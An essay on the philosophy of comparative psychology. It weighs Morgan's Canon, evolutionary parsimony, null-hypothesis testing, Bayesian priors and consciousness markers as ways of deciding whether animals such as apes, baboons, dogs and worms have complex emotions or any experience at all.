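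In 1903, Morgan added that his Canon "by no means excludes" explaining an animal's behavior by a higher mental process if we already have independent evidence that the animal has that process (quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *C. Lloyd Morgan*). So if experiments had shown that chimpanzees get jealous over grooming, a researcher could cite jealousy to explain a squabble over food, even if a simple habit would explain the squabble equally well.

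Morgan meant the Canon to restrain a method that begins with the human case, not to favor simple explanations. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* he argues that we know no mental processes directly except our own, so the study of other minds has to start from introspection. He thought the simplest view of animals was often that they are just like us, and he warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Most psychologists now read the Canon as a rule about simplicity, however, and Thomas (2019), in *Morgan’s Canon*, suggests that it may be "the most misrepresented statement in the history of comparative psychology".

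Morgan's own reason for the Canon was evolutionary. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace it to two assumptions: that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If a lower faculty already produces some useful behaviour, a higher faculty that produces the same behaviour brings no new advantage, so the behaviour is not evidence of the higher faculty. Clatterbuck and Sober think this argument is better than philosophers have allowed, though they do not set out to defend the Canon. One problem is that a faculty may have evolved for its advantages in other situations. Jealousy might have evolved in chimpanzees because it protects alliances, and then also appear in minor squabbles where a habit would have been enough.

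Fitzpatrick wants to abandon Morgan's Canon. Some researchers use it to conclude that the lower explanation is true whenever the data fit both. He objects that they could stay neutral, and that anyone who guards against attributing too much to animals should also guard against attributing too little. Other researchers merely refuse to accept a higher explanation until they have eliminated the lower ones. Fitzpatrick replies that scientists can almost never eliminate every alternative, and that this version still demands extra evidence only for higher explanations.

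Fitzpatrick also thinks the Canon has held back research. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing. A simpler explanation was available the whole time, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers, and Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would not have discovered the dance language if he had settled for it.

Defenders of the Canon can appeal to probability. Sara Shettleworth, who wrote a standard textbook on animal cognition, argues that simple kinds of learning are widespread among animals and sophisticated processes are probably rare, so the simple explanation starts out more likely. Fitzpatrick answers that this depends on the species. Thinking about one's own thoughts is probably too demanding for the brain of a fruit fly, but chimpanzees are close relatives of a species that certainly does it. He proposes a rule he calls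 Evidentialism: endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether they are higher or lower. Andrews, in *How to Study Animal Minds*, likewise wants to replace the Canon with ordinary scientific standards. Evidentialism seems the better rule, because it preserves the useful part of the Canon, the duty to consider simpler alternatives, without presuming that they are true. (Whether a null hypothesis of "no emotion" brings the same presumption back is a separate question about statistics.)

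### Hume's rule

David Hume proposed a rule with the opposite tendency in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), well before the theory of evolution. Kret and colleagues quote the start of the passage, where Hume says we judge animals to be like us internally because they behave like us. He goes on to argue that the causes of these inner workings must be alike too. So if people and animals share a mental operation, the same hypothesis has to explain it in both.

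Hume mainly used this rule against flattering theories of human thought. He complained that philosophers explained everyday reasoning by a subtlety that animals and even children lack, when habit would explain how adults, children and animals all reason. Treating people and animals alike can therefore lower our view of human thought without raising our view of animals. Kret and colleagues make the related point that researchers seldom apply cognitive parsimony to humans. Someone who attributes a young baboon's interruption of grooming to learnt habit should ask whether habit also explains why a toddler climbs onto its mother's lap when she picks up the new baby.

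However, Hume's rule covers only the operations that people and animals share. Whether they share guilt or regret is the very thing in dispute.

### Counting changes on a family tree

Common descent gives a reason, which Hume lacked, for expecting people and animals to have similar inner lives. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), the philosopher Elliott Sober explains when that reason is a good one. He points out that it is sensible to assume other people have navels because you have one, but silly to assume they own a purple bow tie because you do. Your own case is evidence about someone else's only if something connects the two, as ancestry does for navels and perhaps for emotions. Sober applied this reasoning to Morgan's Canon in a 2005 chapter.

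Suppose humans and chimpanzees often give food to a companion who has just lost a fight, but gorillas and orangutans never do.

```
          +-- humans         give food
      +---|
      |   +-- chimpanzees    give food
  +---|
  |   +------ gorillas       do not
--|
  +---------- orangutans     do not
```

Humans share food out of sympathy. Chimpanzees may do so out of sympathy too, or only because a companion stops screaming when its mouth is full. Sober counts the fewest evolutionary changes that each hypothesis requires, assuming that the earliest ancestor on the tree had neither the behaviour nor either of its possible causes.

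- If chimpanzees feed the loser out of sympathy, one change is enough. Sympathy evolved in the ancestor that humans and chimpanzees share with each other but not with gorillas, and both species inherited it.
- If chimpanzees only want quiet, there must have been at least two changes. Perhaps sympathy evolved on the human branch and the wish for quiet on the chimpanzee branch. Or perhaps the shared ancestor wanted quiet, and sympathy later replaced this motive in humans.

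Evolutionary parsimony favours sympathy as the explanation for the chimpanzees' behaviour, while Morgan's Canon favours a wish for quiet. De Waal had been making this kind of argument since 1991.

All mammal mothers nurse their young. Human mothers do so partly out of concern for the child. A mother rat may be concerned too, or she may nurse only because it relieves the pressure of her milk. If concern evolved in the first mammals and every species kept it, there was one change. If the first mammals nursed for relief and concern came later, there were two. Shared concern still requires fewer changes, but the difference means less here. The later change could have happened in the first primates, the first apes or the first humans, and each of these histories needs two changes, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. There has also been far more time for a change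 to happen, since our ancestors separated from those of rats roughly 85 million years ago, compared with about seven million for chimpanzees. Counting changes ignores this difference, because a change counts the same on a long branch as on a short one.

The advantage disappears if we learn that rats nurse only for relief. The tree then needs two changes whatever chimpanzees are like, because concern could have evolved either before or after our line split from theirs. The timing may still favour concern in chimpanzees. If concern was equally likely to evolve at any point in those 85 million years, the chance that it evolved in the last seven million years is only about one in twelve. But that assumes a steady rate of change, which is doubtful for a lineage whose brain roughly tripled in size after the split.

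### How much is one change worth?

Evolution doesn't always take the shortest route, so we need a reason to trust the count. Sober finds one in likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. He makes three assumptions: that a trait is more probable in a descendant if the ancestor had it, that no change is either certain or impossible, and that branches evolve independently once they separate. If M is sympathy and A is the alternative cause, it follows that

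Pr(humans have M | chimpanzees have M) > Pr(humans have M | chimpanzees have A).

Human sympathy is less surprising if chimpanzees are sympathetic too, so it is evidence that they are. Sceptics may object that one species is a tiny sample. Sober compares this inference to drawing a ball from one urn to learn about another. Even one ball is informative if someone filled both urns from the same barrel, though a thousand would be worthless if the urns were unrelated.

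But the inequality does not give the size of the effect. Suppose we begin with a 10% chance that chimpanzees feel sympathy, and that human sympathy is three times as likely if they do. The chance rises to 25%, so they still probably don't. If we had begun at 50%, it would have risen to 75%. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, accepts that de Waal's hypothesis needs fewer changes, but calls it "dubious" to infer that the hypothesis is therefore more probable than its rival. Sober (2026) makes the same distinction in *Ockham's Razor*, using the example of chimpanzees comforting their young. Human empathy makes it more likely that chimpanzees feel empathy when they do this, but not necessarily highly likely.

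Sober's mathematics also shows why closer relatives are better evidence. Each branch has a number for how well the trait at one end predicts the trait at the other, and multiplying the numbers along the path between two species gives the correlation between their traits. To use invented numbers, if the human and chimpanzee branches each have a value of 0.9, the correlation is 0.81. The path to rats goes back along the human branch (0.9), further back to a much older ancestor (0.5), and then forward along the rat branch (0.45), which gives a correlation of about 0.2. This pattern depends on traits changing at a similar rate on every branch. If human emotions changed so much that the value for our branch were only 0.3, the correlation with chimpanzees would fall to 0.27.

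### What tickled apes show

Sober's count only works if the shared behaviour is homologous, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Davila Ross, Owren and Zimmermann tested this for laughter in *Reconstructing the Evolution of Laughter in Great Apes and Humans* (2009), comparing the sounds that young apes and human babies make when tickled. They made more than 800 recordings of 22 apes and three babies (Lab News, *We all love a good laugh*, 2009). The apes were seven orangutans, five gorillas, four chimpanzees, five bonobos and a siamang, which is a large gibbon (National Geographic, *Scientists tickle apes to reveal evolutionary origins of human laughter*).

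According to the paper's summary, reproduced in Cognition and Culture's *The evolution of laughter*, the team coded features of the sounds as traits, as a biologist might code the shapes of bones, and worked out the family tree that best fitted them. The tree for the great apes and humans matched the one that geneticists draw. Five species can be arranged on a branching tree in 105 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. The researchers concluded that human and ape laughter have a common origin 10 to 16 million years ago. The sounds have since diverged. ScienceBlog reports that humans laugh while breathing out, whereas chimpanzees can also laugh while breathing in, and that human laughter has more regular voicing. But gorillas and bonobos could keep breathing out for three to four times the length of a normal breath, an ability that scientists had considered uniquely human.

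This is good evidence that the display is homologous, though the study had only three to seven animals per species. It would be more convincing if the team had also built a tree from an unemotional sound such as coughing. Throats and lungs also differ between species along family lines, so coughs might produce the same tree. Still, the apes made these sounds in the same playful situation as the babies, and by Sober's count it is simpler to suppose that the same state of playful excitement causes the sounds in both.

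The study is weaker evidence about feeling. It measured sounds, and an ape might be in the same bodily state as a baby without experiencing it in the same way. An inherited expression also doesn't have to keep its original cause. Adult humans laugh out of politeness, embarrassment and contempt, and presumably the sound is older than some of these uses. Being tickled isn't a complex emotion, so the result offers little direct support for shared guilt or regret.

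### When the counts are equal

Even an inherited behaviour can have different causes in two species. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reject what they describe as a consensus among comparative researchers that complex tool use, culture and other supposed hallmarks of human thought are far less unique than people once believed. Povinelli, a psychologist, had earlier proposed the "reinterpretation hypothesis" to explain how close relatives could act alike but think differently. He suggests that the ancestors of humans and apes evolved elaborate social behaviour, such as following another's gaze or making up after a fight, without any idea that others have minds. Humans later evolved the ability to think about mental states and started to interpret the old behaviour in those terms, but the old causes still produce much of it.

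The experiments behind this dispute show how hard it is to settle. *Snipping or Editing?* describes an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one enter a room by separate doors and compete for food. The low-ranking animals tended to go for food that the dominant could not see. They may have understood what the dominant saw, but Povinelli and his colleague Jennifer Vonk think the chimpanzees may only have known how a dominant behaves when there is food in front of it.

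Evolutionary parsimony doesn't favour either side here, because Sober counts two changes whether or not chimpanzees can think about other minds. He assumes that an animal must have ordinary beliefs and desires before it can think about anyone else's. If chimpanzees have both abilities, both changes happened before our line split from theirs. If only humans can think about minds, one change happened before the split and one after.

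The same tie arises for any complex emotion that builds on a simpler one. If guilt needs everything that fear of punishment needs, plus some grasp of having wronged another, then both emotions had to evolve, and the number of evolutionary changes is the same whether guilt appeared before or after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Darwin suggested that fear, courage and shame are all homologies in humans and animals, according to *Psychological Categories as Homologies*, but by this reasoning the case for shame is much harder to make than the case for fear. A defender of ape guilt has to find behaviour that guilt would produce and fear would not, such as making amends to a victim who doesn't know who did the damage. If chimpanzees did that, common descent would again be relevant, because it would be simpler to attribute the behaviour to guilt, as in humans, than to some unknown third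 cause.

Sober also suggests a way to test whether a single inner state causes several kinds of behaviour. If one state causes two responses, animals that show the first should tend to show the second, even when all of them have had the same experience. The two responses need not occur together in this way if each is a separate reaction to the situation.

Differences between brains can produce a tie too. Suppose we found that human sympathy depends on a brain structure that chimpanzees lack, and that a different structure makes chimpanzees feed the loser of a fight. Whether or not the second structure also produces sympathy, two structures had to evolve, so both hypotheses require two changes. Human brains certainly grew, and humans acquired language. *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018) treats it as one of the main facts to explain that human cognitive abilities pulled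 so far ahead of those of other animals in such a short evolutionary time. Kret and colleagues accept that unique features of the human brain may alter emotional experience, but they add that every species has a unique brain. A sceptic therefore has to connect a particular difference to a particular emotion, rather than just point out that human brains are special.

Defenders of animal emotions can't rely on evolutionary continuity alone either. Every species has some traits of its own. Only elephants have an elephant's trunk, and the simplest explanation is that its last stages evolved in the elephant lineage. If an emotion's distinctive behaviour appeared only in humans, the simplest explanation would likewise be that the emotion evolved in the human lineage. Common descent makes shared emotions look like the simpler explanation only where other species show the relevant behaviour.

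### From apes to insects

Common descent most strongly supports shared emotions in apes. Many of their displays closely resemble ours, their brains are similar, and our lineages split relatively recently. If someone accepts that a chimpanzee backing away from a snake is behaving as a frightened person would, but thinks the emotion behind it is of a quite different kind, it is fair to ask why. Descent gives at most moderate support for attributing jealousy, guilt or regret to apes, and only when they have done something that a simpler emotion would not explain.

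There is a fairly good case that other mammals feel fear, rage and attachment to their young, since the relevant behaviour is widespread and, some neuroscientists argue, so are the brain circuits behind it. The case from common descent is harder to make for complex emotions such as jealousy. Mice are more closely related to us than dogs are. Suppose dogs and primates act jealously, but mice and rats do not. Either the behaviour evolved in a common ancestor and rodents lost it, or it evolved twice, and each history needs two changes. If other mammals between dogs and primates on the family tree also lacked it, separate evolution would soon become the simpler explanation, and parsimony would give no reason to think that a jealous-looking dog is in the same state as a jealous person. Dogs might still be jealous, but showing this would require evidence from dogs themselves.

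Birds are even more distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor with them lived over 300 million years ago. Basic reactions to danger may go back that far, and Kret and colleagues note that birds share much of the brain architecture once thought to be recent and special to humans. But most mammals don't form lasting pairs, and many birds do, so the pair bonds of geese and humans almost certainly evolved separately. A goose that has lost its mate may grieve, but we can't infer that from the grief of widowed people.

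Common descent provides almost no evidence that invertebrates have complex emotions. Our last common ancestor with insects and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so any complex social behaviour we share with them almost certainly evolved independently.

Octopuses and humans separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because both needed to see. Animals with similar problems might also have evolved similar emotions separately, so a species' evolutionary distance from humans is not evidence that it lacks emotions. For an octopus or a bee, nearly all the evidence for or against emotions has to come from studying that species.

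## Should science assume an emotion is absent until a test shows it?

Researchers who test a species for some ability usually assume that the animals lack it until the results persuade them otherwise. Many regard this as ordinary statistical method, in which researchers keep the null hypothesis unless the data count strongly enough against it. If statistics required researchers to assume that an emotion is absent, the burden of proof in science would always fall on people who think that animals have complex emotions.

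### How a test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether young baboons interrupt their mother more often when she grooms a sibling than when she rests. The null hypothesis is that grooming makes no difference. Even if that is true, the two counts will rarely match exactly, because some youngsters are bolder than others and all of them are hungrier on some days. So the researcher calculates how often such variation alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If it would do so less than one time in 20, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant.

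The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this way of choosing between two hypotheses in the 1920s and 1930s. A Type I error, or false positive, is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error, or false negative, is keeping one that is false. The significance level, usually 5%, is the risk of a false positive when grooming makes no difference. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. As Bausman and Halina (2018) explain in *Not Null Enough*, the usual recommendation is a power of 0.80, which means accepting a 20% risk of a false negative. But few researchers calculate the power of their experiments, and in the behavioural sciences it is often much lower.

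These conventions are stricter about false positives, but Neyman and Pearson did not think they always had to be. In a passage that Bausman and Halina quote, Neyman and Pearson compare the choice to deciding how many judges must agree before a court convicts a prisoner. The number depends on whether the penalty is death or a fine, and on how dangerous it is to release a criminal. They wrote that mathematics can only show how to control the two risks.

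### What it means to find nothing

A test with a power of 0.30 misses a real effect 70% of the time. If baboons' behaviour does change when their mother grooms a sibling, about 70 out of 100 such experiments will show no change. If it doesn't, about 95 will show no change. A null result is therefore nearly as common when there is an effect as when there isn't. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after a null result, put the chance of no effect at only 58%. With a power of 0.80, the same result would raise it to 83%.

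Repeating a weak experiment adds only limited evidence that an effect is absent. Three independent null results, each from a test with a power of 0.30, raise the probability of no effect from 50% to about 71%. This matters for research on apes and other large animals, where a study may include only a handful of individuals.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos use the term "fallacy of acceptance" for treating a failure to find an effect as positive evidence that there is none. A researcher who wants to support a denial has to do more. One way is to decide in advance how large a difference in interruptions would matter, and then collect enough data to show that the true difference is smaller. People who deny an emotion to a species can meet their burden of proof at least partly in this way, but they can't meet it with a null result from six animals.

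Even a powerful test only measures behaviour. In *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, Dacey distinguishes statistical hypotheses, about the distribution of whatever the researcher measures, from substantive hypotheses, about what produces it. "Grooming makes no difference to interruptions" is a statistical hypothesis, and "young baboons get jealous" is a substantive one. A jealous youngster might hold back because its mother bites, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out jealousy. If the youngsters do interrupt more when she grooms, they may be jealous, or they may have learnt that a grooming mother is in the mood to groom. Rejecting the null hypothesis supports both explanations equally.

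### Is it better to miss an emotion than to invent one?

Sober and de Waal had both suggested that standard psychological methods are biased against attributing humanlike traits to animals. If researchers prefer false negatives to false positives, they seem bound to prefer anthropectomy, which is wrongly withholding a human trait from an animal, to anthropomorphism. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, agree that the bias exists in practice, but they deny that Neyman and Pearson's method justifies it when people use the method properly. (They made "anthropectomy" from the Greek words for "human" and "cutting out".)

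Andrews and Huss's main argument distinguishes staying silent from saying something false. If baboons are in fact jealous, a researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis has missed a truth but hasn't asserted a falsehood, while a researcher who announces that baboons are not jealous has. In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, a shorter version of the argument, they call the second mistake a "Type IIA" error. Scientists may well have reason to prefer silence to a false claim, but that gives them no reason to prefer a false denial to a false attribution, because both are false claims.

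Sceptics can reply that they aren't denying anything, only waiting for evidence. Andrews and Huss answer by quoting the end of a paper by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, which says that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it", where "it" is the human ability to reinterpret the world in symbolic terms. Andrews and Huss say denials like this are common in the literature. Their answer works only against sceptics who make such denials.

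Andrews and Huss also ask why "animals lack the trait" should be the null hypothesis. A textbook they cite recommends choosing a dull or disappointing outcome as the null. But some people would be amazed if animals could read minds, and others would be equally amazed if our closest relatives shared none of our psychological traits. They conclude that neither starting point is better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes their view that "the onus is on the skeptic" to explain why the sceptical hypothesis is the right null.

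This goes slightly too far, because a statistical null hypothesis has to predict something definite. "Grooming makes no difference" does, whereas "baboons are jealous" leaves open whether jealous baboons interrupt twice as often or only slightly more often. Bausman and Halina make this point about null hypotheses in general. It is a good practical reason to begin the calculation from "no difference", but it has no bearing on whether baboons are jealous.

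The third part of Andrews and Huss's case bears most directly on complex emotions. Researchers readily accept that animals feel fear or want food, often on the basis of ordinary observation, but they treat happiness and grief as special human traits that need special proof. Some sceptics justify this by saying that happiness and grief are terms from folk psychology, the everyday concepts people use to explain one another. But the same sceptics use other everyday concepts in their own papers, including memory, goals, desires and fear. Andrews and Huss find no systematic account of which traits should count as special, and conclude that nobody should build the distinction into a null hypothesis.

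Andrews and Huss are right about the criterion they discuss. A sceptic could offer a better one, for example that grief requires an animal to remember a particular individual and register that it is gone, whereas fear requires neither. That would be a reason to ask for more evidence of grief than of fear, but the sceptic would have to argue that grief does require these things. Andrews and Huss accept that worrying about anthropomorphism is still useful, because it leads researchers to define their terms. Someone who writes about "friendship" in baboons should say which of the many human relationships called friendship it resembles, and how.

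### Null hypotheses in name only

Bausman and Halina argue that a statistical null hypothesis deserves its privilege because, in a well-designed experiment, it describes the influence of things that researchers already know about and have tried to control, such as the animals' ages or the order of the trials. They disagree with philosophers who say it deserves this privilege because a hypothesis of no effect is simpler, since it posits less. Researchers can estimate how much noise the known influences cause from the variation within each group. When physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, they reported a chance of one in 3.5 million that background processes alone would produce a signal at least as strong as the one they observed. These processes were known to exist, so the physicists had to rule them out as a sufficient explanation before they could claim to have found something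 else.

The hypothesis that an animal has no complex mind isn't like this. Bausman and Halina's example is Povinelli's proposal that chimpanzees competing for food follow rules about behaviour without understanding what their rivals see. Penn and Povinelli call this the null hypothesis, and say that researchers must falsify it before they have any evidence that chimpanzees understand other minds. They also conclude that it is probably true of all non-human animals, because researchers have failed to falsify it.

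Bausman and Halina call the hypothesis that the chimpanzees followed rules a "pseudo-null". It is a rival explanation of what the chimpanzees did, and it enters the discussion only after the statistics are finished. It doesn't predict how the data will be distributed in a given experiment. Its supporters usually wait for the result and then describe a rule that would have produced it. They also have to assume that chimpanzees have the particular rules needed, which is disputed, whereas everyone agrees that the order of trials can affect an animal's performance.

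A sceptic who claims that a young baboon interrupts its mother's grooming out of habit also needs evidence, because this claim does more than deny jealousy. It implies that the youngster has had the right experiences to form the habit, and that it responds to its mother's mood and not to the sibling she is grooming. If so, it should interrupt just as often when she grooms an unrelated adult, which we would not expect if it were jealous of the sibling.

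The sceptic's best answer is that researchers have found learning by association in a vast range of animals, so habit is the more likely explanation. Bausman and Halina accept that earlier evidence may make one hypothesis more probable from the start. They only ask that its supporters say so and present the evidence, without claiming the authority of statistics. This seems right, although the evidence that nearly every animal can learn is weaker support for a particular habit than it looks, because it doesn't show what this animal has learnt.

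Scientists outside the study of animal minds also place the burden of proof on the more complex explanation. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell tried to explain why some species in a community are common and others rare using only chance births, deaths, migration and the formation of new species, without any differences between the species. The ecologists Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala showed mathematically that a community in which such differences matter a great deal can produce exactly the pattern his model predicts. Hubbell accepted that the cause can't be identified from the pattern alone, but still argued that a good fit "shifts the burden of proof" to anyone who wants a more complex theory. Yet if both explanations predict the same pattern, the good fit of the simpler one is not evidence against the other.

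According to *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation*, comparative psychologists still often treat the hypothesis involving the simpler mental process as the default, and accept it on less evidence than they would demand for an equally good but more complex one.

### The best-evidenced default, or none

Science could keep a default but choose it differently. Mikhalevich (2015), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, argues that researchers currently use the most parsimonious hypothesis as their null hypothesis, and so attribute too little to animals. She proposes that they instead use the hypothesis with the best evidence behind it. Researchers could then still control the risk of error as they do now, while taking account of what they already know.

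Her rule gives different defaults for different cases. For a chimpanzee backing away from a snake, the default would be fear. For a dog cowering beside a broken vase, it would probably be fear of a scolding rather than guilt, at least for anyone who accepts what Wynne and de Waal say about such dogs. This is an advantage, because neither believers nor sceptics would win every time. De Waal's own practice fits this rule better than it fits his general statements about the burden of proof.

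Dacey objects that a default gets the same privilege "whether it wins by an inch or a mile". Suppose the evidence slightly favours jealousy over habit in baboons, and overwhelmingly favours fear over every alternative in chimpanzees that meet a snake. Mikhalevich's rule would make both jealousy and fear defaults, and researchers would then require strong evidence to give up either. That would be a mistake in the case of jealousy, because a modest finding should be enough to change their minds.

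Dacey would have no defaults. Like Fitzpatrick, he wants researchers to compare the available explanations against everything they know and favour whichever accounts for it best. They would still need null hypotheses for statistical tests, but they can use "grooming makes no difference" as one without assuming that either habit or jealousy is the answer until somebody disproves it. For deciding what to believe, this is the best of the proposals so far, because it gives no explanation more credit than the evidence supports.

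Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, separates the "actual hypothesis", which researchers think the evidence supports, from the "working hypothesis", which they adopt because it leads to good experiments. A primatologist could think jealousy in baboons only moderately likely and still design a year's fieldwork around it. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* goes further and argues that the field shouldn't settle on a single rule, because competition between approaches is worth preserving. That is sensible as long as researchers remember which hypotheses they adopted for convenience. Sebo worries that they won't, since people tend to find an idea more plausible because they have been working with it.

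### Starting probabilities

Researchers can use Bayes' theorem instead of a default assumption. They assign a starting probability, or prior, to the hypothesis that an animal has some emotion, and adjust it as evidence comes in. The size of the adjustment depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the animal has the emotion than if it doesn't.

Suppose a certain behaviour is twice as likely in an animal with the emotion as in one without it. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.1 that the animal has the emotion gives odds of one to nine in favour. Seeing the behaviour doubles the odds to two to nine, a probability of about 0.18. Someone who started at 0.5 would move to 0.67, and someone who started at 0.9 would move to 0.95. All three have responded correctly to the evidence, but they still disagree almost as much as before. If the behaviour were 20 times as likely with the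 emotion, they would be much closer together.

| Starting probability | After behaviour twice as likely with the emotion | After behaviour 20 times as likely with the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Starting assumptions matter most when the available tests barely distinguish an emotion from its alternatives, because most of a person's conclusion then comes from what they assumed at the start. When a good experiment exists, believers and sceptics should soon move towards each other, provided neither began completely certain. Someone who starts by giving the emotion zero probability will never move, whatever the evidence. "Absent until proven" is therefore a reasonable scientific attitude only if it means a low probability rather than a settled denial.

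Several weak findings can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If each of five behaviours is twice as likely in an animal that has the emotion as in one that doesn't, seeing all five is 32 times as likely, which raises a starting probability of 0.1 to 0.78. But if one habit would produce all five behaviours, seeing the other four adds little to seeing the first.

The numbers are also open to dispute. A sceptic may think habit would make young baboons interrupt just as often as jealousy would, in which case the interruptions are no evidence either way. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it does show what the two sides disagree about. The starting probability should reflect whatever is already known about the species, including the evidence from common descent. Sebo suggests 25, 50 or 75% as possible starting probabilities that a being is conscious when it resembles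 others that clearly are. He also allows a range, such as 10 to 90%. One observation that is twice as likely if the being is conscious as if it isn't would narrow that range only slightly, to between 18 and 95%.

### The worm trilemma

The most radical proposal is about consciousness in general, not any particular emotion. To find out which animals are conscious, scientists mostly identify abilities and brain structures that go with conscious experience in humans, then look for these markers in other species. In *Animal sentience research*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) defend eight such criteria for pain, which they had earlier applied to crabs and their relatives. The criteria include having nerves that detect harm, having brain regions that combine information from different senses, giving up something valuable to avoid injury, and seeking out painkillers.

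Andrews thinks this method proves too much. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, points out that it meets three of the eight criteria, since it detects harmful stimuli, reacts less to them under opiates and can learn by association. On the scale that Crump and colleagues use, three criteria amount to "substantial evidence" of sentience. Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, a summary of an article from 2024, says that this leaves three options:

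1. Accept that the worm is conscious.
2. Reject the particular markers that it has.
3. Stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

Andrews chooses the third. In her view, nobody can sort conscious animals from unconscious ones without a secure theory of consciousness, and the way to get one is to assume that all animals are conscious and study how. She thinks researchers would learn more by asking what a bee's experience is like and how it differs from a crab's than by repeatedly asking whether each has any experience at all. She treats this assumption as revisable. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a comment on a public statement about the evidence for consciousness in animals, she says that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

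Irvine herself answers that the criteria aren't equally important. The worm fails several, including combining information from different senses, which she thinks is probably central, so she concludes that it probably isn't sentient. Crump and colleagues welcome this. They call their scale a rule of thumb that anyone may depart from for a good reason, and they think Irvine has given one. Barrett adds in an online discussion that the worm's failure is unlikely to reflect a gap in the research, because scientists have mapped every connection in its nervous system.

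Others would make the markers more exact. The worm can make simple trade-offs between risk and reward. Brown and Birch argue in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain* that whether such behavior is evidence of consciousness depends on the kind of trade-off and the kind of nervous system that produces it. This is a version of the second option, but it still allows trade-offs to count as evidence in other animals.

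Andrews could answer that such refinements assume what they are supposed to discover, such as that consciousness requires combining the senses or having more than 302 neurons. Branding, in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, quotes her argument that anyone who counts a missing feature against consciousness is relying on a theory of what consciousness requires, and that science has no such theory yet. Branding largely agrees with her, and gives the analogy of a metal detector that cannot pick up titanium and so can stay silent even when there is metal in the ground.

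But when a metal detector stays silent, metal is somewhat less likely to be there. Branding himself makes this objection to another of Andrews's comparisons, with a Covid test, because a negative result lowers the chance that you are ill even though it doesn't show that you are healthy. Likewise, if finding a marker raises the probability of consciousness, looking for it properly and not finding it must lower that probability, if only slightly. Suppose that 20% of conscious species have some marker and 2% of unconscious ones do. Finding it in a species raises a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.91, while its absence lowers it only to 0.45. As Sebo also observes, the presence of a marker can therefore be much stronger evidence for consciousness than its absence is against it, though its absence is still some evidence.

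This weakens the claim in Andrews (2022), *All Animals are Conscious*, that markers "all but" guarantee a positive answer for any animal researchers study, even a sponge, which has no neurons. Markers would guarantee that only if researchers counted the ones they found and ignored the ones they looked for but failed to find. Her worry about theory is harder to dismiss, because the figures of 20% and 2% are invented and nobody currently has real ones.

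Her own proposal has a similar weakness. Branding describes a circle in which we need a theory to know which animals are conscious, but need to know which animals are conscious to build the theory. Assuming that all animals are conscious breaks the circle, but if sponges feel nothing, a theory that fits every animal will be a theory of something other than consciousness. Comparing conscious and unconscious processing within one animal, as Andrews also hopes scientists will do, would provide safer evidence because it doesn't require assuming that sponges are conscious.

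The working hypothesis that animals with fairly complex brains are conscious is probably a good way to generate experiments on how they are conscious. But the evidence does not support the claim that every animal is conscious.

### How researchers weigh markers now

Andrews has since written with Birch and Sebo, who are both readier than she is to rely on markers. *Evaluating animal consciousness*, their short essay in *Science* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2025), defends the scientific study of animal feelings. York University quotes their principle that when humans and other animals behave alike, and conscious experience best explains the behaviour in humans, the behaviour "could be considered evidence" of experience in the animals too. They call it evidence, not proof, and its weight depends on what else could produce the behaviour. In a passage quoted by SciTechDaily, they give the example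 of language, which in people is a marker of particular conscious thoughts and emotions. Large language models imitate conversation so well that language alone is not strong evidence of consciousness in a system that isn't human. They describe the evidence across species as "limited and mixed".

*Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* similarly argues that markers can change how plausible we find sentience in a group of animals but don't remove the uncertainty. Crump and colleagues decline to give their criteria numerical weights, because experts disagree about which ones matter most and any figures would be arbitrary. That is honest, but it means a Bayesian calculation about consciousness currently has to use guesses where measurements matter most.

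*Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) presents the dispute as a conversation. The sceptic brings up blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in the affected area but still respond to objects there. One such patient walked down a long corridor and avoided every obstacle. If people can do that without conscious vision, the sceptic argues, then complex behaviour in animals is no evidence of experience. The moderate character replies that a feeling of excitement explains why a dog chases a ball very well, and much better than a special unconscious kind of excitement, which we would never invoke for a child at play.

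Birch's moderate has the stronger argument in this exchange. Blindsight shows that behaviour can mislead us about experience, which weakens behavioural evidence but doesn't make it worthless. The moderate also thinks scientists should worry less about false positives when the treatment of animals depends on the answer, but that is a moral argument and needs to be discussed separately.

### Back to complex emotions

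None of this shows that any animal is jealous or feels guilt. If every animal is conscious, a worm might faintly experience being touched, but that would be no reason to think it grieves. Andrews assumes only that animals have some experience, and complex emotions belong to her second question, about what kinds of experience each species has. A similar default for complex emotions, such as "all animals feel guilt", would be absurd. An animal could also have jealousy as an emotion even if nobody could establish that it felt anything.

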